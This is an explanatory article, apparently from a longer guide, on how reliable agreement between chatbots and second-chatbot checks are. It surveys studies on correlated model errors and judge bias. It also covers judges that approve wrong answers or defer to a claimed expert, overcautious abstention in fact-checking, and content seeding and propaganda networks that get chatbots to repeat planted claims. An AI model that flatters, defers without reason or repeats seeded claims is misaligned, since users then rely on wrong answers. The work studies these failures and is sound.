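Unanimous answers to hard questions can still be reliable. The panel did about equally badly on AIME-2025 and MMLU-Pro, but it never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer on AIME-2025, while it did so on 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. Wrong answers to AIME problems can scatter across nearly a thousand numbers, whereas MMLU-Pro offers at most nine wrong options, and one of them is often more tempting than the rest. The perfect AIME scores for unanimous answers cover only 16 answers in total, so the true accuracy of such answers could be as low as about 83%.

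The models are also highly accurate on MATH-500, so they are seldom all wrong. They agreed on a wrong answer to only two of the 500 problems.

The GPQA figure comes from 26 unanimous answers, six of which the marking program counted as wrong. Liu found that two of the six were right but in a form the program didn't recognise. Counting those two as correct would raise the accuracy of unanimous answers to 85%. In the other four answers, the models made the same assumption or omission. For example, all four models gave the energy change of a chemical reaction per mole, the usual convention, when the answer key gave it per gram. Chatbots that have learned the same convention will all apply it, even when a question calls for something else.

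The percentages for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be too low. Models of this generation usually score above 80% on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4.1, an older model, got 48% on GPQA in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Some of the answers Liu describes are numbers or phrases instead of option letters. Perhaps the prompts left out the options, or the program rejected more right answers than the two he found.

Liu found a similar pattern in computer code, counting two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs from the same test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split.

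Chatbot agreement can be much less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones in the same subject. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question, apparently all from one model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, all eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, they agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Different chatbots would probably have disagreed more often, but their unanimous answers still shouldn't be expected to be as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones.

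### Where a panel adds little

Kohli's panel of nine models was worth only 2.18 independent votes, which is strong evidence against relying on the number of models. Still, a user would benefit from knowing which verdicts were unanimous, because those were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority was right 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for OpenAI's two models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than with all nine models, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also lowered the panel's worth, to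 1.94 votes, and reduced its accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* used ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two sets of instructions each. When the judges chose the better of two answers, their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. On average, they were right only about 63% of the time.

A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which is closer to what a user would consult, was far more accurate but much less independent. The models chose the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors were independent. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than the average single model.

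A higher number of effective votes doesn't guarantee better answers, either. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone.

A study of legal questions, which are closer to those a user might ask, found a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, so the majority missed a right answer that another model had given on about 14% of them.

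When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be inflated by questions that only one or two models missed, since when only one model is wrong, there is no other wrong answer to compare with. But even a much lower figure would help explain why wrong answers could win the vote.

Still, when all 15 models gave the same answer, it was right at least 95% of the time, since they were all right on 95 questions and all wrong on five. Of those five, two had "both" or "none" as the right option, one depended on a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine, so they don't look like five shared misconceptions about the law.

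### Questions that call for judgement

Agreement is harder to interpret when experts disagree about the answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from online mathematics lessons. The possible reasons included a slip in carrying out the right method and a "conceptual gap", meaning a mistaken mathematical idea. The models could also classify an extract as not containing enough information.

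Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the labels two human coders settled on after discussion. The models' majority label scored 0.568 against the human labels, slightly below the best single model.

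All three models tended to diagnose conceptual gaps. Of the errors that the human coders labelled as slips, the models classified 61% as conceptual gaps. The models labelled only 9% to 10% of cases as having too little information, compared with 21% for the coders. In one extract, the pupil stated two intermediate steps before the recording became too unclear to make out the final answer. The coders gave no diagnosis, but all three models classified the case as a conceptual gap.

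The human labels are imperfect. The two coders disagreed on 29 of the 100 extracts before discussing them, with a kappa of 0.588, and the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. All the models also worked from the same codebook and the same 17 examples, which may have made them more alike. Still, if the recording doesn't support a diagnosis, three matching diagnoses don't make it better supported.

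*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares reactions to texts using a measure of excess agreement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 with each other, while two human readers scored only 0.040. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 with itself when given the same prompt again. Someone who asks both chatbots how readers will react to a difficult letter may therefore get little more variety than from asking one of them twice, and much less than from asking two people.

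### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of questions. A mathematics problem normally has one answer that anyone with the skill can verify. Kohli's human annotators often disagreed with one another, and experts had to discuss the tutoring labels, so some of the models' apparent errors in those two studies may be reasonable interpretations.

Agreement is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers, because models that are wrong are more likely to choose the same wrong one. They have two wrong labels to choose from in Kohli's test, but only one wrong option when they pick the better of two answers. Users rarely supply a list of options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found that removing the options from medical exam questions lowered models' average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Users who ask open questions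 should therefore expect more errors than exam scores suggest, but they can often give more weight to a specific answer that several chatbots produce.

Large differences in ability between chatbots can make a majority vote less accurate than the best chatbot alone, even when their errors are independent. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and two others are right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker chatbots sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right. But when all three agree, they are right 95% of the time. A panel can therefore be good for finding out which answers deserve more trust even when its majority vote is a poor way to choose an answer.

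Real panels vary in the same way. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), majority votes among small models on medical questions were right 72.2% to 78.9% of the time, depending on which models took part. The best single model was right 77.7% of the time and the worst 43.7%. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) combined only the strongest models on *BioEVAL*, a set of 359 bioengineering questions. The best model alone and the top three combined both scored 90.0%, while the top five combined scored 91.1%, a gain of about four questions.

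How useful a panel looks also depends on what it is compared with. Kohli points out that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge, while he compares his panel with the best judge. The table shows both comparisons. The averages for the first two tests come from the individual models' published scores.

| Test | Models | Average model | Best model | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
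| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Medical exams (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 12 | About 82% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Better of two answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 92% | About 93% | 93.3% |

The majority beats the average model in every row, by nearly ten points for Colombian law, but never beats the best model by more than a fraction of a point. Even the best four-model panel Nananukul and Kejriwal could find, once they knew all the answers, scored only 89.4%, about one point above the best single model.

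### When the user doesn't know which chatbot is best

Liu argues that the best model is an unfair standard for a panel, because a lay user doesn't know which model is best, but concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. Kohli acknowledges that identifying the best judge requires correct answers to compare it with. In his tests, Qwen3-32B was the best model on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For someone choosing a chatbot at random, the right comparison is with the average model, and a panel is clearly better than that.

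But few users need to choose a model at random. In the Colombian test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each did better than the majority answer of the 15-model panel, so a user could have beaten the panel by picking any of these four, without knowing which was best. The ranking was largely stable across ten areas of law, so a general impression of which models are strong would have been useful in most of them. The case for a panel over a randomly chosen model is more convincing when the user can't tell which model is answering, or when the strong models are too close to rank.

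But a well-known brand doesn't guarantee a strong model. Companies often put a smaller model in the free version of a chatbot, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests the smaller models scored 8.7 points below larger ones from the same companies. A user may gain more by switching to a stronger model in the chatbot they already use than by adding more chatbots.

Even someone who knows which chatbot is best can learn from asking others, because the best one's mistakes may look like its right answers. In the example with one strong chatbot and two weak ones, confidence in the strong one's answer rises from 90% to 95% if both weak ones agree with it. If both contradict it, the strong chatbot is still right 80% of the time, so looking the matter up is better than letting the majority decide.

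Asking one chatbot the same question several times can also help flag wrong answers. On AIME-2024, Liu found that agreement among one model's answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between models did, although the single model's answers were less accurate. That result comes from only 30 problems, and repeating the question doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time.

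## Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's answer

A checker, unlike the members of a panel, sees the first chatbot's answer. It can therefore check the answer line by line and identify a faulty step, but the answer can also sway its verdict.

### Three ways to ask for a check

Someone with the labetalol answer on screen can open a new chat with a second chatbot and ask for a check in one of these ways:

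- Paste the answer and ask whether it is right.
- Paste the answer and ask what is wrong with it.
- Ask the original question first, then paste the first chatbot's answer and ask for a comparison.

Asking a second chatbot whether the answer is right takes the least effort, but that chatbot can approve the answer without calculating the dose itself.

Asking the second chatbot what is wrong with an answer will probably produce more objections, to right answers as well as wrong ones, because the question implies that there are errors. Suppose the first chatbot is right 80% of the time, and the checker objects to 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. An answer that draws no objection is then right 94% of the time, but one that draws an objection is still right 73% of the time. An objection alone is therefore weak evidence of an error, and the user has to look at its content. For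 example, if the checker writes that 500 mg is above the starting dose in the package leaflet, the user can look up the dose in the leaflet.

If the checker gives its own dose before seeing the first chatbot's, the first answer can't influence it, so a match is as strong evidence as one between two chatbots asked separately. Comparing the two answers afterward can show why they differ. If the checker drops its own dose after reading the other one, the user should still treat the two original answers as a disagreement, because the checker may have changed its answer without finding a mistake.

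### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on the first chatbot's accuracy (a), the share of right answers the checker approves (t) and the share of wrong answers it approves (f). The share of approved answers that are right is

at / (at + (1 − a)f).

Suppose the first chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. If the second chatbot approves 95% of the right answers (760) and 20% of the wrong ones (40), then 95% of the 800 answers it approves are right.

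Shared errors raise f. Suppose the checker would have given some of the wrong answers itself and always approves those, but still approves only 20% of the other wrong answers:

| Wrong answers the checker would also give | Wrong answers it approves | Approved answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 95.0% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% | 90.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 86.4% | 33% |
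| 75% | 80% | 82.6% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 79.2% | 100% |

In the last row, approval slightly lowers the chance that an answer is right, because the checker rejects a few right answers and no wrong ones. The checker also approves 960 of the 1,000 answers, compared with 800 in the first row, so a user who sees only the verdicts might think the first chatbot had improved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a model that approves everything would give any chatbot a perfect score.

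Some chatbots approve most of the answers they check, including the wrong ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, an approval raises the probability that feedback is valid from 92.5% to only about 94%.

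Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest checker, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also 16.2% of the valid feedback. Because valid feedback was much more common, nearly four in five of its rejections would have been mistakes.

Adding checkers helped little under majority vote, since most of the 14 checkers agreed to reject only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 objected. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed the human labels to choose this threshold, but the result suggests that a few objections among many approvals deserve attention.

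How useful a checker is depends on which chatbot's answers it is checking. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If the first model were right 80% of the time and the checker approved 95% of its right solutions, an approved solution would have a 92% chance of being right at the 68% rejection rate, but only an 82% chance at the 17% rate.

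Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A stronger model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution reads well. Both Qwen models come from the same company, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers rejected fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. A checker is therefore likely to miss many of the errors that remain in the best chatbots' answers.

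A checker can also reject a correct answer, particularly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the checker's own solution.

### Approving errors the checker would make itself

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind of check. Nine models acted as judges, marking other models' written answers to 8,707 questions right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers also gave 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's.

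Chatbots acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the link remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

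Kim and colleagues tested something closer to having the checker answer first. They graded other models against one model's answers. Every model they used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right, so both are wrong on 20%. If their wrong answers there match 60% of the time, as they did on average on the Helm questions, the judge counts another 12% of the weaker model's answers as right and gives it 72%. A stronger model that is right on the judge's 80% and on another 10% would get 86% instead of 90%. It would lose the 10% that it alone gets right and gain 6% for wrong answers that match the judge's. A checker that answers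 first avoids being swayed by the other answer, but it can still make the same mistake.

A checker from another model family should share fewer of the first model's errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. They measured the gain from a check by subtracting the first model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the answers the checker approved. By this measure, the gain in the table above is 15 percentage points in the first row and 6.4 in the third. In their tests, the gain was generally largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Checkers also accepted a larger share of wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own.

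Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family, though slightly less likely to approve those from other families. A strong chatbot can therefore be a poor checker of its own family's answers even if it checks other families' answers well. The test used only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may differ for today's leading chatbots.

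Panickssery and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that models judging summaries could recognise their own writing and preferred it. A user can avoid that bias by choosing a different model as the checker, but results from Goel and colleagues suggest that a milder version remains whenever the two models make similar mistakes.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for the same problem among 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Their first measure of dependence averages this quantity over all questions:

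easiness × (1 if both models fail, otherwise 0, minus the probability that both would fail independently).

The probability accounts for each question's difficulty, and the easiness factor gives more weight to questions that most models get right, because a joint failure on those is more surprising. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, beyond what that option's general appeal would explain.

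They estimated both measures on biology and psychology questions, then had three models judge answers to law and business questions. The more dependent a judge and another model were, the less often the answers it approved from that model were right, relative to its approvals overall. The rank correlations were 0.51 and 0.52, and about 0.45 on a set of mathematics problems. A plain correlation of the two models' errors did not predict the judges' behaviour.

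Part of this link may come from differences in accuracy. If a checker approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, then 86% of the answers it approves will be right for a model that is 80% accurate, but only 70% for a model that is 60% accurate.

Kuai and colleagues also used their measures to combine the three judges' votes. Each judge's weight increases with its accuracy and decreases with its dependence on the other judges and on the model whose answer it is judging. The weighted vote was correct 88.2% of the time, and a simple majority vote 84.7%. But weighting by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so nearly all the gain came from giving more accurate judges more weight. Both weighting methods also need questions with known answers.

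### Who the answer seems to come from

Users who ask a second chatbot to check an answer often say where the answer came from, and this can change the second chatbot's verdict. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes/no questions along with a line stating that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given a certain answer. The supplied answer was right half the time, so it carried no information about which answer was correct.

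The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it. A model that would have answered a yes/no question wrongly anyway also matches a wrong suggestion, so the first column shows how often the models were wrong without one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
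| Reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Answers attributed to friends had about the same effect as those attributed to other models. Answers attributed to experts had a much larger effect, due only to the label. When one expert and one language model supposedly disagreed, the models being tested rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time.

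Someone who writes "my doctor told me 500 mg, is that right?" is therefore more likely to get a mistaken approval than someone who attributes the figure to a chatbot. It is safer not to mention any source. However, the experiment supplied only a yes-or-no answer, while a full chatbot answer also contains reasons, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive or give the checker something to find fault with.

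If a user pastes in two answers and asks which is better, their order can also affect the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts. A user can ask again in a new chat with the order reversed, and ignore the verdict if it changes. Repeating the check in the same order adds much less, because errors were correlated across one model's repeated votes (0.66 to 0.97).

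### Checking a claim against the same evidence

Checkers often differ both in what they have read and in how they judge it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, separated the two by giving every model the same passages. They used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Each claim came with its recorded evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

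A single model with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 claims. When it read the passages five times in different orders and the majority decided, it got 196 right. The researchers compared this with a more elaborate check called a Tribunal. Two roles quote passages for and against the claim, and an auditor judges what each quotation shows without knowing what it was meant to prove. Software checks that the quotations are genuine and works out the verdict, or gives none if the auditor accepts none of the quotations.

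On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 164 claims because it often gave no verdict. It was more useful as a check on the single model. The single model was right on 73% of the 166 claims where the Tribunal reached a verdict, and on 86% (114 of 132) of those where their verdicts matched. Letting the Tribunal overrule the single model whenever it reached a verdict gave 195 right verdicts, about the same as the vote of five and at a similar cost, but it also replaced seven right verdicts with wrong ones.

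A larger auditor, or one from a different family, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. When a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the single judge and filled every role in the Tribunal, matching verdicts were right 86% of the time. With Google's Gemma as the auditor, the figure was 82%. Of the 124 claims that both larger models got wrong when judging alone, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115. This similarity may explain the apparent conflict with what Lu and colleagues found about different families.

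Many of those errors probably came from excessive caution. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while the larger one and Gemma replied that there was not enough information.

On its own, the larger Qwen model judged only 156 claims correctly, 30 fewer than the smaller one, mostly because it abstained more often. This is weak evidence against larger checkers in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the instructions using the smaller model and ran all the models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

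### Asking a chatbot about a post on X

On the social network X, people often check a claim in a post by replying and asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether it is true. People write most of these posts, but the chatbot's task is the same as when a user pastes in another chatbot's answer. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault et al., 2026) analysed about 1.67 million such requests to Grok and to Perplexity's account on X, made between February and September 2025.

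When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same research, covering 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok wasn't necessarily wrong in the other 42% of cases, because the professionals disagreed with each other almost as often. Many of the posts must have been hard to rate, and no chatbot could have agreed with all three fact-checkers on every post.

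Wack and Warren collected a newer sample of requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true, so it did not simply call every post true. They then had a Perplexity model with web search judge some of the same posts. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably in part because they exclude mixed verdicts and posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Nobody compared these verdicts with an answer key, so the figures don't show how often the two were right when they agreed.

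X lets users add context to misleading posts through Community Notes, but 84.4% of the posts in the sample had no note that a reader could compare with Grok's verdict. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes. Grok's replies were often hard to check, since only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches without identifying them.

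Breaking news is particularly difficult for a chatbot to check. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes Grok's problems during that year's war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers a later conflict in the region, reports that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but in other cases answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language organisation Factnameh. In those cases, Grok could draw on the fact-checkers' investigation, and readers could consult a named source.

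### When a check helps

A check helps most when errors are easier to find than to avoid. A hard Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly see whether a completed grid repeats a number. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on specialist or general knowledge, because a checker needs much the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to give one.

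A second chatbot working from memory has no easier way to check the usual starting dose of labetalol than the first had to recall it. It would be better placed to check a calculation based on the dose, such as how many tablets are needed for 30 days. A user can therefore ask the second chatbot to check the calculations and look for contradictions, and treat its approval of the underlying facts as much weaker evidence.

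A check can also help when the second chatbot has evidence that the first lacked. If the first answered from memory, the user can give the second the package leaflet and ask it to quote the sentence that states the starting dose. Finding and reading a passage is usually easier than remembering a figure, and the user can read the same passage.

The user needs to read the quoted passage, because a model may treat an irrelevant one as proof. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their test with the relevant evidence removed, and the smaller Qwen model still ruled on 43 of the 300 claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the remaining passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal quoted that passage and ruled the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, so checking that it appeared in the source would not have exposed the mistake.

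## When agreeing chatbots have read the same web pages

Choosing chatbots from different model families reduces the errors they share from training, but it doesn't help if they all search the web and rely on the same page. A chatbot that would have answered correctly from memory can then make the same mistake as the others, because the mistake is on the page they all read.

### How a web page becomes an answer

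Suppose a user with web search switched on asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol. Companies disclose little about how their products choose pages, but two studies, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, and Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, describe much the same process:

1. The chatbot decides whether to search at all.
2. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "labetalol initial dose adult hypertension".
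3. A search engine returns candidate pages for each query.
4. Ranking software scores the candidates and discards most of them.
5. The product copies passages from the remaining pages into the model's input.
6. The model writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, and the product attaches links.

If a page that wrongly gives the dose as 500 mg ranks highly in two products' searches, both models receive the same sentence at step 5. They can then give the same wrong dose even if they share no training data.

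When two chatbots have read the same page, their agreement mainly shows that both read it correctly. Suppose the page has an 80% chance of being right about a yes/no question, and each chatbot independently misreports it 5% of the time. One chatbot is then right 77% of the time, and two that agree are right about 80% of the time. Adding more chatbots that read the same page can't raise this above 80%. If the two had read different pages, each equally reliable and independent of the other, they would be right 92% of the time when they agreed.

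Tannenbaum notes that the links at the end of a chatbot's answer need not include every page that influenced it, and cites a study of about 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages chatbots apparently visited and those they cited. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 8.8% of the answers cited nothing.

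### How often chatbots cite the same pages

Audits usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists. Two lists of five links with one link in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 11%.

Different products rarely cited the same pages when Tannenbaum compared the links that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for the same 15 questions on one day in June 2026. In 85% of the comparisons between two products, the two had no page in common. For the ten questions where all four products gave links, no two products shared a page among their first five links.

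That study is small, and its author works for a company that monitors chatbots' citations. All the questions were about software for that market. The comparison counted a page as shared only if the web addresses matched exactly, so a tracking tag added by one product would make the same page look like two. But tags don't change which website a link leads to, and the overlap in websites was also small, at 2.7%.

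The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos covers much more ordinary questions and supports the same conclusion. The four products cited 26,266 different pages. Their separate page counts add up to only 998 more than that, so at most 4% of the pages were cited by more than one product. The same calculation for websites shows that between 16% and 48% were cited by more than one product. Products therefore often use the same sites but link to different pages on them.

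Liu and colleagues asked ten products 120 questions in March 2026 and compared the sites that each product cited most often. On average, two products' top-20 lists overlapped by 20%, but Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten sites. English and Chinese products mostly relied on different sites, so a user who adds a Chinese chatbot to a panel may get more varied sources.

Two other studies, *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), compared AI products with ordinary Google results. Two more, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) and *Ask Again* (2026), repeated the same question within one product. The table gives publication dates, except in the first two rows, which give the date of the test.

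| Sources compared | Date | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from two AI products (Tannenbaum) | June 2026 | 0.8% |
| Websites from two AI products (Tannenbaum) | June 2026 | 2.7% |
| Websites from an AI system and from Google's top ten results (Chen and colleagues) | January 2026 | 4–15% |
| Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*) | April 2026 | 18% |
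| Websites from repeated runs of one product (*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*) | March 2026 | About 30–50% |
| Websites from repeated runs of one product (*Ask Again*) | November 2026 | 38–85% |

The questions differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Someone who asks the same chatbot again will often get an answer based on some of the same sites, but will usually see different links after switching products.

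Answers that cite different sites can still be similar, and they may draw on the same evidence. *Ask Again* compared ranked lists that ChatGPT produced after running the same search query, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical lists. Pairs of lists that cited the same sites averaged 0.82, and pairs that cited different sites averaged 0.77. Much of each list may have come from the model's training, or the different sites may have carried much the same information.

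### Different links with one origin

Suppose a health site misprints the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg, and two other sites copy it. Three chatbots each cite a different one of the three sites. An audit of their citations would find no overlap, even though all three answers come from the same misprint.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, copies in this way. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original content. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the sites as "seemingly independent", but a story that appears on three of them is still only one report.

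Copies can also reach chatbots through more respected sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors repeatedly used Pravda pages as sources. Wikipedia was the most cited site in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, with about 3.6% of all citations. If one chatbot cites a Wikipedia article and another cites the Pravda page that the article used as its source, the two links look like an encyclopedia entry and a news report that independently support the same claim.

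AI-written pages may make the origin of a claim harder to find, because a model can reword what it has read without naming the source. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a detection program, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, since the program missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. When a chatbot agrees with an AI-written page, the agreement may come from a shared model or source, though the page may still be correct.

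### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist. The term comes from research on search engines by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd. On such a topic, chatbots that would normally find different pages may all have to use the same few.

Suppose that one page on a topic is false and that three chatbots each read five pages at random. If the topic has 200 pages, all three will read the false one about once in 64,000 attempts. If it has ten, they will all read it once in eight attempts, and if it has only five, they always will. Search engines don't choose at random, so a highly ranked false page can reach every chatbot even when a topic has many pages. But this is more likely when a topic has few pages, and there are then fewer to contradict the false one.

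Chen and colleagues found a weak version of this effect in shopping questions. When they asked about lesser-known brands, most systems' overlap with Google's results rose by three to four percentage points, and the overlap between AI systems rose by about one point. These brands still had plenty of reviews, so the questions were far from a real data void.

Content seeding means publishing pages so that chatbots will retrieve or learn a claim and repeat it. Companies sell it as a marketing service. Liu and colleagues tested it by publishing articles on three topics and then questioning ten chatbot products for a week. The topics were an invented concept that no page had mentioned before, a matter of opinion already widely discussed online, and an invented product.

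Eight of the ten products cited the articles on the invented concept within the week. The table describes each product's answers from the day it first cited an article.

| Topic | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated its distinctive details |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Widely discussed opinion | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The first and last rows differ as one would expect if existing pages compete with new ones. But there was only one topic of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to the particular topics. The rates also exclude products that never cited an article and, for the other products, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated its details.

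A chatbot can cite a page without repeating what it says. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation, but none of those answers contained the articles' distinctive details. A user who finds the same link under two answers should therefore check whether both take the claim from it.

#### A hot-dog contest that never happened

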